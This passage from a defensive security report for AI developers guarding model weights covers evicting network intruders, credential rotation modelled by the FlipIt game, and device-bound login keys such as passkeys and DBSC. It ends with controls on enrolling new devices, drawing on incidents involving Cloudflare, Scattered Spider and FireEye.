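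The intruder began trying these credentials on 14 November. By the next day they were inside the company's internal wiki and its system for tracking bugs and tasks. They searched for information about remote access and secrets, and opened 36 task records, including some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. Responders who discuss an eviction on the company's usual systems should expect the intruder to look for those discussions and read them.

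On 16 November the intruder used one of the software accounts to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare later removed the software account. On 22 November they installed a remote-control program on the server. They then viewed 120 source code repositories and copied 76 of them to the server, ready to take away. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the intruder had taken the copies, so it treated them as stolen.

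An automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled the software account 35 minutes later, then found and disabled the fake employee account at 17:23. The intruder had also set up a remote-control program as a way to stay without a login. The last sign of the intruder came at 10:44 the next morning, more than 17 hours after the team had disabled both accounts, and the team removed the program about an hour later.

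Cloudflare then did the job again on a far larger scale. For over a month, much of its technical staff worked on a single project, in which they

- replaced every credential used in the company's live systems, more than 5,000 in all
- examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder
- reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network
- returned the equipment from a new data centre in Brazil to its manufacturers, and replaced it even though they found nothing wrong.

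The account comes from Cloudflare itself. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare hired, investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

Even careful staff are likely to miss some credentials in a large rotation. If they handle each credential correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a rotation of 5,000 credentials will miss five on average, and the chance of missing none is less than 1 per cent. More careful staff would help, but a company gains more from keeping fewer long-lived credentials and letting software produce the list. When nobody knows whether a credential is in use, revoking it is the safe choice. If Cloudflare's staff had been right that nothing used those four, revoking them would have disrupted nothing.

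### Acting early or waiting for the full picture

If responders disable the one account they have found, the intruder learns of the discovery and can switch to another. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an incident running indefinitely on other machines without the organisation's knowledge. Both risks are reasons to watch quietly until responders have fully mapped the intrusion, and CISA's long preparation phase is based on the same reasoning.

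Nelson and colleagues advise each organisation to decide for itself how to weigh a quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker. They caution that a deliberate delay "can be dangerous", because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems.

For model weights, the case for acting early is stronger than the case for waiting, because a company can repeat a failed eviction but cannot recall a copied file. Suppose that losing the weights would cost a company a thousand times as much as repeating the eviction, and that acting today would certainly make a repeat necessary. Waiting one more day would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the file that day were below one in a thousand. Few responders could justify an estimate that low while an intruder is in the network and they don't yet know the full extent of the intrusion.

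CISA's timetable gave departments up to 90 days from the discovery of further intruder activity to finish the work. That may be tolerable for the kind of loss it was made for, in which an intruder reads email, but an intruder could steal a weight file on the first day.

A developer can handle the machines that hold weights separately from the rest of the network. It can immediately cut their outgoing connections and suspend all access to the stored files, then take longer to investigate everything else. The intruder may notice and fall back on hidden credentials, but those would no longer give access to the stored weights. Because this would interrupt research and possibly service to customers, the developer should decide in advance who may order it at any hour.

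### How often to replace credentials when no alarm has sounded

Some intrusions raise no alarm. A company can limit these by replacing credentials and rebuilding machines on a schedule, even when it doesn't know whether anyone has broken in. In *FlipIt* (2012), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues modeled the problem as a game to study how often to do this.

A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a key or a server. Either can move at any time, and a move takes control at once but carries a fixed penalty. The defender might move by resetting a password, and the attacker by breaking in again. Neither side sees the other's moves, and a player learns who had control only by moving. Each player's score, called the benefit, is the fraction of time in control minus the average penalty for moving.

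In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and start at a random moment. Let the defender reset every *d* days and the intruder break in every *a* days, with the defender at least as fast, so that *d* is no larger than *a*. The intruder's average share of control follows in three steps:

1. At most one break-in falls between two resets, and the chance that one does is *d*/*a*.
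2. A break-in is equally likely at any point between the resets, so on average *d*/2 days remain until the next reset removes the intruder.
3. The intruder therefore holds the resource for (*d*/*a*) × (*d*/2) days out of every *d*, which is a share of *d*/(2*a*).

With a reset every 10 days and a break-in every 30, the intruder's share is 10/60, or one sixth, because the intruder gets in once a month and stays for five days on average. If the defender resets less often than the intruder breaks in, the same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives the intruder a share of 1 − *a*/(2*d*). The table applies both formulas to an intruder who breaks in every 30 days.

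| Time between resets | Intruder's average share of control | Average length of a stay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 83% | 75 days |
| 30 days | 50% | 15 days |
| 10 days | 17% | 5 days |
| 1 day | 1.7% | 12 hours |

These figures are averages over the random start. If resets come exactly every 10 days and break-ins exactly every 30, each break-in falls the same length of time after a reset. An intruder who always arrives just after a reset would hold the resource for a third of the time, and one who always arrives just before a reset would hold it for almost none.

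In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied the game to passwords and keys. They noted that an intruder who can learn the reset schedule can break in just after each reset and keep control nearly all the time. They therefore recommended random intervals in place of the common 90-day password reset.

Van Dijk and colleagues proved that evenly spaced resets work better than random ones against an opponent who learns nothing during the game. Suppose the defender in the example kept the average of 10 days but drew the intervals from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last reset would not help predict the next one. An intruder who breaks in every 30 days would then be in control about 32 per cent of the time, up from 17. A company that fears a patient intruder inside its network should probably use random intervals anyway, since such an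 intruder can watch for resets.

Bowers and colleagues also suggested hiding when resets happen, for instance by not logging them. But responders need those records after an incident, so restricting who can read the log seems a better compromise.

Frequent resets shorten an intruder's control and can also make the attack unprofitable. Suppose each break-in costs the intruder as much as 20 days of control are worth. If the defender resets every *d* days, an intruder who doesn't know the schedule gains an average of *d*/2 days of control per break-in, so the attack loses money if resets come more often than every 40 days. An intruder who knows the schedule can gain the full *d* days, so the defender must reset more often than every 20 days to make the attack unprofitable. Both results match the general thresholds given by Bowers and colleagues.

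The defender can keep this up only if each reset takes few resources. In one version of the game, the defender resets at random times and the intruder learns when the last reset happened. The defender's benefit in that version rose from about 0.13 when a move took both sides the same resources to 0.75 when it took the intruder four times as much. Bowers and colleagues proposed virtual machines, which staff can restore from a clean copy in minutes, and keys split among several servers, so that a thief has to break into all of them. The game therefore supports having software renew tokens every hour much more strongly than making people invent new passwords every month.

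The model rests on assumptions that an AI developer should check before relying on its numbers:

- There is a single resource. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014), in *FlipThem*, extended the game because real systems have several that an attacker can target.
- Every break-in costs the same. In practice a second one may be much cheaper, because the intruder already knows the network.
- Control has a steady value per day. A weight file gives up most of its value in one successful copy, so the length of the longest stay matters more than the share of time. If copying took one day, nine in ten break-ins would leave enough time under a 10-day schedule.
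- A reset really removes the intruder.

The last assumption is the most important and the least safe. If each reset in the 10-and-30-day example had only an even chance of removing the intruder, independently of the others, the intruder's share would rise from 17 to about 44 per cent. An intruder who holds a credential that is never reset has control all the time, however often the others are reset. The Trivy team's rotation in March 2026 would count as a move in the game, yet it did not take control back. Frequent resets therefore can't make up for replacing credentials in the wrong order or leaving some out.

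### When the intruder holds every secret the owner holds

Cryptographers have studied what a defender can recover after losing secrets, and under what conditions. One line of research, on a defence called proactive security, assumes a mobile adversary, an intruder who moves from machine to machine and may eventually control each of them, but never too many at once.

A company could, for example, split a signing key into five parts on five servers, so that any three can sign together but two cannot. Every night the servers exchange random numbers to change all five parts without changing the key, and then delete the old parts. An intruder who copied two parts on Monday and two different ones on Tuesday has four parts but cannot sign, because no three are from the same day. The scheme fails if the intruder controls three servers between two refreshes. It also needs a way to clean the servers,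 because an intruder who stays on one will see each new part as it arrives.

Post-compromise security is a related idea from secure messaging. Suppose a thief copies all the secret keys from someone's phone. The two phones in a conversation regularly create fresh random values and mix them into their shared key. A thief who only listens can't calculate the new key from the old secrets and the messages between the phones, so the conversation becomes private again. But an active thief who sends their own fresh values in the owner's name at the right moment can share the new key with the other phone and shut the owner out.

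If the researcher from the first section asks her company for a new credential over the network, the company's system can identify her only by the messages it receives. Her computer produces those messages from her stored secrets and some fresh random numbers. An intruder with a complete copy of the secrets can choose random numbers too, and can send the same kind of messages. No rule can therefore refuse the intruder without also refusing her. A longer exchange or stronger encryption makes no difference, because the intruder can carry out every step that she can.

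Recovery therefore needs something that the intruder lacks. The company can carry it out while the intruder cannot take part, which CISA ensures by disconnecting the network. It can also require physical presence, for example by having the researcher collect her new security key at a desk where a colleague recognises her. A list of approved staff or a clean copy of the software also helps if the company has kept it where the intruder could not change it. Sending the new credential to an old email account, or accepting an old token as proof, adds no protection when the intruder already has both.

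For everyday use, a company needs a way to tell employees from intruders that doesn't require a trip to the office each time. A key stored in a chip that never releases it can provide one, because an intruder could copy everything else on the laptop and still not have the key.

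## What do device-bound keys stop, and what do they leave open?

A device-bound key is a private key that a hardware chip creates and uses but will not export. An intruder can't copy the key, but they can often use it while they control the laptop that contains the chip. They don't need the key at all if the company also accepts a weaker proof of identity.

### How a signature proves possession of a key

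When the researcher logs in, the identity provider sends a random value, called the challenge, and her security key signs it with its private key. The identity provider checks the signature with the matching public key, which it stored when she enrolled.

RSA, a widely used signature method, lets someone check a signature without being able to make one. In a toy version, the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7.

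1. The server sends the challenge 5.
2. The chip raises 5 to the power of 7, divides the result by 33 and returns the remainder, 14.
3. The server raises 14 to the power of 3 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the challenge.

If the next challenge is 7, the correct answer is 28, so an eavesdropper who replays 14 fails. Anyone could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use a number about 600 digits long, and nobody has shown how to factor such a number in a reasonable time.

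This method withstands three thefts that would defeat a password:

- An intruder who steals the identity provider's database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything.
- An intruder who lures the researcher to a fake login page gets no code to reuse, and the real site rejects a signature made for the fake one.
- An intruder who copies the laptop's disk gets at most an encrypted form of the key that only the original chip can open.

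The third protection depends on the hardware. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set the rules for logins to US government systems, count a key as exportable unless protected hardware generates, stores and uses it where other software can't read it. The computer's main processor must also be unable to reprogram that hardware to release the key. The hardware can be a separate security key or part of the computer, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in most Windows computers or the Secure Enclave in recent Apple computers.

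### Passkeys and the address of the site

Many websites that accept such keys use a pair of standards called FIDO2. One, WebAuthn, defines how a website asks the browser for a signature. The other, CTAP, defines how the browser communicates with a separate security key or phone. Users know the resulting credential as a passkey. iTnews' *New account hijacking defences for Google Workspace and Chrome* notes that each passkey belongs to a single website, so an intruder can't try it on other sites.

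Suppose an intruder copies the company's login page, puts it at a similar-looking address and lures the researcher there. The intruder's server starts a login at the real site and passes the challenge to her browser. If the company relied on six-digit codes, she would type hers into the copy, and the intruder would enter it at the real site within seconds. With a passkey, the browser looks for a key made for the address she is visiting and finds none. Even if the browser obtained a signature, the signed message would contain the fake address, and the real site would reject it. She doesn't have to notice the misspelled address, and nobody can talk her into reading out the key because she has never seen it.

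Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync through an online account, such as an Apple or Google account. Synced passkeys resist phishing as well as device-bound ones and survive the loss of a phone, but the private key has to leave the device that made it. An intruder who takes over the online account may be able to load the key onto their own device, and replacing the researcher's laptop would not remove that copy. This risk is probably acceptable for a shopping account, but it is hard to justify for an account that can read model weights.

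NIST excludes synced passkeys at its highest level, Authentication Assurance Level 3. According to NIST, a login at this level must also have

- a private key that isolated hardware protects and will not export
- two different factors, for example a security key and the PIN that unlocks it
- resistance to phishing and to the replay of recorded exchanges
- a sign that the user intends to log in, such as a touch on the key
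- a time limit, so that the user logs in again at least every 12 hours.

NIST recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity, but does not require it.

A passkey on a phone can also log in a nearby laptop, usually after the user scans a code on the laptop's screen. An intruder could start a login and try to trick someone into scanning its code. NIST therefore requires the two devices to make wireless contact when they first pair, over a range of no more than 240 metres, the longest it expects from Bluetooth. This stops an intruder in another country, but not necessarily one within wireless range of the user's phone.

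A login that meets all these requirements can still leave the browser with a bearer token. Someone who copies the token an hour after login could use it for another 11 hours, and their activity would keep the session from looking idle.

### Tokens that work only with a key

FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) uses the term "lift and shift" for copying a bearer token to another machine. It presents two defences: DPoP for tokens that applications obtain through OAuth and Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) for browser sessions.

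With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the application makes a key pair, and the identity provider puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the application sends the token and a short signed statement of the time, request type and address. The service checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token can't sign a new statement, and a copied statement is valid only briefly and for one type of request to one address.

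Mutual TLS does a similar job when the connection opens. On an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The token carries the fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate. This works well between a company's own servers but is more awkward for people's browsers, because someone has to install and renew a certificate on every device. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) describes an earlier proposal, origin-bound certificates, in which the browser would generate its own certificates as needed.

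Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS requires the key to stay in a chip. If an application stores its DPoP key in an ordinary file beside the token, malware that can steal the token can also steal the key.

Some websites try to detect stolen sessions without any key, by checking whether the user's network address and browser type have changed since login. The same 2024 paper points out that a user who has merely moved to another network can also fail this check, so it can't reliably identify a thief.

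### How DBSC protects a browser session

A website keeps a user logged in with a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with each request. Most session cookies are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and criminals steal them with malware called infostealers and sell them. Birgisson and Monsen (2023), in *Device-Bound Session Credentials*, explain that a browser cannot protect cookies from malware that has the same rights on the computer, because the browser itself has to read them. They and other engineers at Google therefore designed device-bound session credentials (DBSC) to keep the lasting secret in a chip and give the browser only a cookie that soon expires.

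The steps below follow Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Google's guide for website developers.

1. After the user logs in, the website sends an ordinary cookie and an invitation to register a bound session.
2. The browser has the chip make a new key pair, then sends the website the public key in a signed message.
3. The website stores the public key with the session and replaces the ordinary cookie with one that lasts 10 minutes in Rubery's example.
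4. When that cookie has expired, the browser holds back the user's next request and contacts the website's refresh address, which returns a challenge.
5. The chip signs the challenge. The website checks the signature against the stored public key and issues another 10-minute cookie, and the browser then sends the request it held back.

The user doesn't see any of this. Helme adds in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless* that every session gets its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track a device across sessions.

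DBSC requires a signature at each refresh rather than at each request, because security chips are slow. A shorter cookie lifetime gives a thief less time but requires more signatures. With a 10-minute cookie, someone who uses a website for eight hours needs 48 refreshes, and a cookie stolen at a random moment has 5 minutes left on average. With a 3-minute cookie, the figures are 160 refreshes and 90 seconds. Helme recommends a lifetime of 3 to 5 minutes at most. Rubery warns that very frequent refreshes may exceed the number of signatures a computer's TPM allows, because all the programs on the computer share it.

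Technical reviewers at W3C, the web's main standards body, objected to DBSC's design. Their objection is discussed in the replies to *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), which announced the planned release to other browser developers. The reviewers wanted a lower-level design and disliked having the browser start each refresh. They predicted that DBSC would be easy for Google's current partners to adopt but hard to adapt later. Birgisson replied that a company with many applications behind one login could not realistically rewrite them all to start their own refreshes. Google went ahead, and one of the engineers who supported the release argued that a design that is too high-level is easier to correct later than one that is too low-level.

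Google released DBSC for Chrome on Windows in early 2026. The release version is Chrome 145 in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* (Rubery) but Chrome 146 in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), possibly because the rollout was gradual. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, reports a similar rollout on Macs from Chrome 147, using the Secure Enclave. DBSC has been on by default since May for business and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

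Other websites have to add DBSC themselves, and other browsers have been slower to adopt it. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), a vendor's guide updated in October 2026, reports that Microsoft lists DBSC in Edge 147, Apple has announced nothing for Safari, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has taken a negative position on it.

### A cookie stolen five minutes before it expires

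Suppose the researcher logs in at 09:00 and malware on her laptop copies her session cookie at 09:05. The table uses the lifetimes in Rubery's guide, 30 days for an ordinary cookie and 10 minutes for a bound one.

| Time | Ordinary session | Bound session |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The website issues a 30-day cookie | The chip makes a key and the website issues a 10-minute cookie |
| 09:05 | Malware sends the cookie to the thief | Malware sends the cookie to the thief |
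| 09:06 | The thief uses the session from another computer | The thief uses the session from another computer |
| 09:10 | Nothing changes | The cookie expires; the researcher's laptop signs a challenge and gets a new one, but the thief's computer cannot |
| 09:11 | The thief still has access | The website refuses the thief's requests |
| 30 days after login | The cookie expires | |

The cookie's short lifetime would not be enough without the key. If the website gave a new 10-minute cookie to anyone who presented the old one, the thief could renew it as easily as the researcher.

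The thief also doesn't lose access sooner if the researcher's browser refreshes early, for example at 09:08. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes introducing DBSC at Report URI, a web security service. He tried to treat any use of an old cookie as theft, but genuine users started getting logged out at random. In one case, a browser sent an ordinary request 205 milliseconds into a refresh that took 1,235 milliseconds, so the request carried the old cookie. His website now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time.

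The thief therefore has five minutes. Copying one terabyte of weights in that time would take a connection of about 27 gigabits per second, which an egress limit should prevent. But many services check a cookie only when a request starts, so a download that begins at 09:09 may continue long after 09:10. A service that holds weights should recheck the session during long transfers. The thief could also easily enrol another phone in five minutes, so the company should require a new signature from the security key before accepting any change to how the researcher logs in.

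### How much has session theft fallen?

The only reported result seems to come from Google. Ackerman and colleagues write that Google has seen a "significant reduction in session theft" for sessions protected by an early version of DBSC. They give no figure and do not explain how Google counted thefts or what it compared them with. The claim is plausible, since a buyer of stolen cookies can do little with one that expires within minutes. But it covers only bound sessions, and thieves may have switched to users without bound sessions. Chrome's rollout on Apple computers could allow a better comparison, because Google has left some users in a control group without DBSC.

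Report URI wrote its first DBSC code in May 2026 and began offering DBSC at every login on 1 September (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). About three weeks later, 67.7 per cent of its active sessions were bound. This figure reflects how many users had a suitable browser and device and doesn't measure how many thefts DBSC prevented. Report URI's customers are mostly security professionals and developers, so an ordinary website might get a different result.

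### Malware that stays on the laptop

A chip that will not export a key will still sign with it for programs on the same computer. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), states that the protocol does not prevent an attacker from accessing a session while they are on the user's device. Malware could request a signature from the chip whenever a cookie expires, or send each new cookie to the intruder. It could also route the intruder's requests through the researcher's browser, so that they reach the company from the expected laptop with the correct key.

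W3C argues that DBSC still helps because it forces malware to act on the device, where defenders can detect and remove it more easily. That argument is stronger for a company that monitors its laptops than for people at home. DBSC is also more effective against criminals who collect cookies from thousands of computers than against a state group that plans to stay on one laptop for months.

A device-bound key makes it much simpler to evict even the state group. When the company disconnects the laptop, the intruder can no longer use the key, and any cookie they have copied expires within minutes. If the intruder had copied an exportable key, disconnecting the laptop would not lock them out, and the company would have to find and revoke every credential the key could still renew.

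A security key that requires a touch limits the malware further, because the malware can't produce a signature unless the researcher touches the key. W3C chose not to build DBSC on WebAuthn partly because WebAuthn expects a deliberate action from the user, whereas DBSC has to refresh cookies silently. A company can use both, with DBSC for the session and a touch for each download of weights. Most security keys have no screen to show the researcher what she is approving, so malware could still wait until she expects to touch her key and substitute its own request. For the most sensitive actions, a second person should approve the request on another device.

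### Weaker ways to log in

An intruder can bypass a device-bound key if the website also accepts something easier to steal. DBSC deliberately allows this so that nobody gets locked out. According to Report URI, a user whose computer has no suitable chip gets an ordinary login. That policy makes sense for a public website, but it left nearly a third of Report URI's active sessions in September relying on cookies that a thief could use on any computer.

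Temporary faults can have the same effect. Rubery lists several cases in which Chrome skips a refresh, such as when the TPM is busy or the refresh address does not respond. He suggests that websites keep a second, long-lived cookie for these cases but still require the short-lived one for sensitive operations. That requirement is essential because a thief with the long-lived cookie could otherwise get access to sensitive data by looking like a user whose TPM was busy.

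A programming mistake can remove the protection without anyone noticing. In the first version of DBSC at Report URI, the browser registered its key while loading the user's account page. Both operations saved the whole session record, so whichever finished last overwrote the other. When the account page finished last, the website lost the public key, treated the browser as one that did not support DBSC, and accepted the ordinary cookie. Helme found that the logs still showed successful registrations and no errors. He fixed the problem by storing the key separately. His experience suggests that a company should count the sessions that are currently bound, rather than successful registrations, and should test whether a cookie copied to another computer stops working.

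Older login systems have a similar weakness. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) found 180 websites that offer to remember a device so the user can skip the second login check next time. On websites that recognise the device by a cookie, an intruder who has the user's password and that cookie can skip the check too. Letting people who have lost a security key log in by text message instead creates another weak route, because an intruder can claim to have lost the key.

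An AI developer can be much stricter than a public website because it chooses its employees' computers. It can refuse unbound sessions on every system that reads weights, and give each researcher a second security key so that anyone who loses the first doesn't need a weaker way to log in. Refusing unbound sessions will sometimes stop legitimate work when a chip fails, but that seems acceptable when only a small group of people has access to weights.

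Software keys could make such a rule harder to enforce. Ackerman and colleagues write that Google is exploring them for devices without secure hardware. Helme refused to support them at Report URI because a website might mistake a key that malware can copy for one held in a chip. Software keys would still stop a thief who took only the cookie, but a company would need to know which kind of key each session used.

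### Physical attacks and the maker's keys

Someone with physical access to a security key or laptop can try to extract the private key from its chip. They might open the chip or try a side-channel attack, such as measuring how long each signature takes and how much power the chip uses, since both can vary with the secret numbers in the calculation. NIST recommends resistance to side-channel attacks at its highest level but does not require it, and it advises organisations to choose products that have passed independent security tests.

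These attacks usually require expertise, equipment and time with the device, and each yields only one person's key. If a researcher reports a missing key at once, the company can revoke it and limit the damage. But a state group could easily borrow the key overnight and return it, and she may not notice. A design flaw is more serious because it affects every device of the same model, and some security keys cannot receive software updates. A company therefore needs a record of who has which model and a stock of replacements from another maker.

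A company also needs evidence that a key is in a chip. The hardware can provide it in a signed statement called an attestation. During manufacture, the maker puts an attestation key into the chip and certifies it with its own signing key. When the researcher enrols her security key, the chip makes a new key pair for the login and signs the new public key with the attestation key. The company then checks the signature and the maker's certificate to confirm that genuine hardware of a known model holds the private key.

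This evidence is only as reliable as the maker's control of its keys. A thief who had the maker's signing key could certify a program that imitated a chip, and the company would then accept login keys that could be copied. A thief who extracted the attestation key from one device could do the same until the company stopped accepting that key. To depend less on attestation, the company can enrol each security key itself before giving it to an employee, and later accept only the public keys on its own list. It still has to trust the maker to build a chip that won't export keys.

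DBSC does not offer websites this check. Ackerman and colleagues explain that Chrome sends no attestation data, to protect users' privacy, and W3C says the standard does not guarantee which device a session belongs to or what state that device is in. A website therefore has to trust that the browser stored the key properly. A developer that needs stronger evidence has to get it another way, such as by admitting only laptops it manages and checks.

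### An intruder who is there at registration

A device-bound key proves that the chip in use is the one that was registered, but not that it belonged to the right person at registration. W3C warns that an intruder who controls the browser when a session begins can register a key stored outside any chip, or one stored in the intruder's own chip. Attestation would catch the key stored outside a chip but not the one in the intruder's chip, because that chip is genuine.

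Single sign-on, in which one login at the identity provider opens many services, gives an intruder more chances to register a key. Suppose malware reaches the researcher's laptop after she has logged in to the identity provider. She has not yet opened the company's model-testing service, so that service has no key for her. The malware starts a login there, and the identity provider approves it without asking for her security key because she already has a session. The malware then registers a key it made itself, which the intruder can use from anywhere.

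To close this gap, the draft standard lets the testing service ask for the key the browser registered with the identity provider before the malware arrived. W3C stresses that the service must then refuse sessions with any other key. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues said they were still working on this and on a way to bind sessions to a key the company already trusts, such as one in a hardware security key.

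Helme found that single sign-on could leave a user with a working session but no bound key. After a login through an outside identity provider, Chrome did not send the session cookie with the registration request, so his website rejected the request, and Chrome did not try again. He solved this by offering registration on the next page the user opened from the website itself. Most AI developers use single sign-on for their staff, so they should check that these logins produce bound sessions.

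An intruder's key, like the phone enrolled during the stolen session, keeps working until the company finds it and removes it from the researcher's account.

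## How should the enrolment of new keys and devices be controlled and watched?

A company should accept a new key or device only after a check that an intruder with a stolen session or a convincing story can't pass. It should also tell the account's owner about every new key, and keep a record that the intruder can't alter. These precautions matter more once a company uses strong login keys, because an intruder who can't copy a researcher's key may try to get the company to accept another key in the researcher's name. That key will then pass every check at login. NIST's *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, written for an earlier edition of its identity guidelines, treats adding a key as somewhat more sensitive than an ordinary login, because an attack that nobody notices may give lasting access.

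Companies accept new keys in four situations.

| Situation | What often counts as proof of identity | How an intruder can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| A new employee gets a first key | A temporary password | Log in first to an account that has no key yet |
| An employee adds another device | The session already open | Add a device from a stolen session |
| An employee recovers an account after losing a key | A saved code, or one sent to another address | Find the saved code or take over the other address |
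| The help desk or an administrator resets an account | Answers given over the phone | Impersonate the employee |

### Accounts that have no key yet

MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Manipulation* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods, warns that some systems require only a username and password to enrol an account's first device, or to enrol a device on a dormant account. APT29, the group MITRE links to the SolarWinds campaign, guessed the password of one such dormant account and enrolled its own device. The entry also reports that Scattered Spider, a criminal group, registered devices to keep its access to victims' networks.

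When a company starts requiring a second login check, accounts created earlier can become vulnerable. Push Security's *Device Enrollment* explains that the next person to log in to such an account may be prompted to enrol a device. Anyone who has the password can then enrol their own.

MITRE recommends blocking enrolment on inactive accounts and allowing a first enrolment only from trusted places or devices. If an AI developer enrols each security key before handing it over in person, no account is ever without its first key. This doesn't help if the new employee is an impostor, so the developer has to catch impostors during hiring.

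### Adding a device from a stolen session

*Persistent MFA Circumvention in an Advanced BEC Campaign on Microsoft 365 Targets* (2022), by the security company Mitiga, describes an intruder who took over an executive's Microsoft 365 session through a fake login page. Less than a minute after opening the account management portal, the intruder had added a second authenticator app. Microsoft did not ask for another proof of identity because the session's token recorded that the executive had already given one. According to Mitiga, customers could not change this at the time.

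Shorter sessions would have made little difference to an intruder this fast. The company needed a fresh check for this action, one that a fake page could not relay.

Criminals have since made this routine. In January 2026, callers posing as IT staff told employees to update their login settings on a page that imitated their company's own. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a group labelled UNC6661 used the logins stolen this way to register its own devices. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by Google's incident response business Mandiant, confirms that intruders in this wave enrolled unauthorised devices. In *Welcome to BlackFile*, Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026) describe a second group, UNC6671, that opened the victim's security settings as soon as it got in and registered a device. They estimate that UNC6671 targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and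 the UK.

UNC6671's callers often told employees that their company was moving to passkeys. Larsen and colleagues point out that this story also gives employees an innocent explanation for any security alert that follows. An employee who believes she has just set up a passkey will expect a notice about a new device and probably ignore it.

Microsoft has followed a similar campaign of phone calls to employees since May, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers call employees' personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026). The intruders added a phone number, an authenticator app or a software token to the employee's account, and it kept working after the stolen session had expired. In several cases the investigators' only lead was an employee who remembered the call, because it had come to a personal phone that the company did not manage.

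The security company Arctic Wolf found that fake help-desk callers most often targeted directors, vice presidents and other executives, according to Help Net Security's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (2026). But Cisco's incident responders, quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026), concluded that callers in the third quarter were looking for anyone who would believe their story. The two companies may have seen different groups of callers. Either way, strict enrolment rules should cover all staff, including the chief executive.

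Certificates need the same control. IntelFusions' *Fake IT help desk calls lead to stolen admin certificates* (2026) summarises an intrusion in which a company's certificate service let an ordinary user request a login certificate in someone else's name. The intruders tricked employees into handing over remote control of their computers, then obtained certificates for three highly privileged accounts. Neither resetting the administrators' passwords nor reinstalling the first infected computer would have revoked these certificates. A company should therefore list every service that issues credentials and make sure none lets the requester choose whose name goes on a credential.

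### A convincing call to the help desk

Security keys that work only on the real site would defeat the fake login pages in these campaigns. But an intruder could still phone the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a key, and ask for a replacement.

FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory updated in July 2025, describes how the group does this over several calls. The group first finds out what the help desk asks before resetting a password. It then collects one employee's answers from further calls, social media and leaked databases. Finally, it asks a help desk agent to reset the password and move the second login check to a device the group controls.

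Harder security questions are a weak defence against well-prepared callers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook* recounts evidence that Rob Elsey, an executive at the British retailer Co-op, gave to Parliament about an attack in 2025. The caller answered several security questions correctly and gained control of an account. Co-op detected malicious behaviour about an hour later. That is faster than in most intrusions, but an hour can be long enough to copy a weight file.

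Service desk agents can't rely on recognising an employee's voice either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Your Service Desk Agents Can’t Out-Talk an AI* cites an FBI warning that cloned voices can sound nearly identical to the real speaker, and argues that an agent's judgement should not be the final check.

The FBI and CISA also report that Scattered Spider often joins its victims' calls about the incident. A company that tightens its reset procedure during an intrusion should identify everyone on the call before explaining the new steps.

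### The second phone at FireEye

In late November 2020, the American security company FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive at the time, described what followed in testimony to Congress (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, 2021). Such alerts were common whenever a popular new phone came out. Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes him calling this one a "severity-zero alert", by which he apparently meant the lowest priority. Staff still asked the employee about the second phone, and the employee had not registered it.

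More than 100 employees then investigated and found that the intruder had reached the tools FireEye used to test its customers' security. The company announced the theft on 8 December, but the investigators still did not know how the intruder had got in. After following almost every other lead, they took apart the SolarWinds software on one of their servers and found malicious code hidden in its updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code the next day. By Mandia's account, the campaign had breached dozens of organisations and left thousands more exposed.

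The phone alert started the investigation, but experts needed about two more weeks to find the malicious code, and few companies could have done that work themselves. But any company can copy the step of asking the employee whether she added the device. As the passkey calls of 2026 show, an employee who has been deceived may honestly say that she did, so staff should also ask whether anyone told her to and which device she added.

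### What each control stops

No single check covers all four situations, so a company that holds model weights should combine several.

| Control | What it stops | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh signature from an existing device-bound key | Someone with only a password, token or stolen session | Malware that gets the user to touch the key; a user who has lost the key |
| Company-owned hardware only | An intruder enrolling their own phone or key | Someone with a stolen company device |
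| Recovery in person or by verified video | A caller who knows the right answers | A forged document or convincing fake video |
| Approval by a second person | One deceived or dishonest help-desk agent | An approver who agrees without checking |
| A waiting period before sensitive access | Theft within hours of a successful deception | An enrolment that nobody questions during the wait |
| Notice through a channel the new device cannot reach | An enrolment the owner knows nothing about | A notice the owner ignores or has been told to expect |
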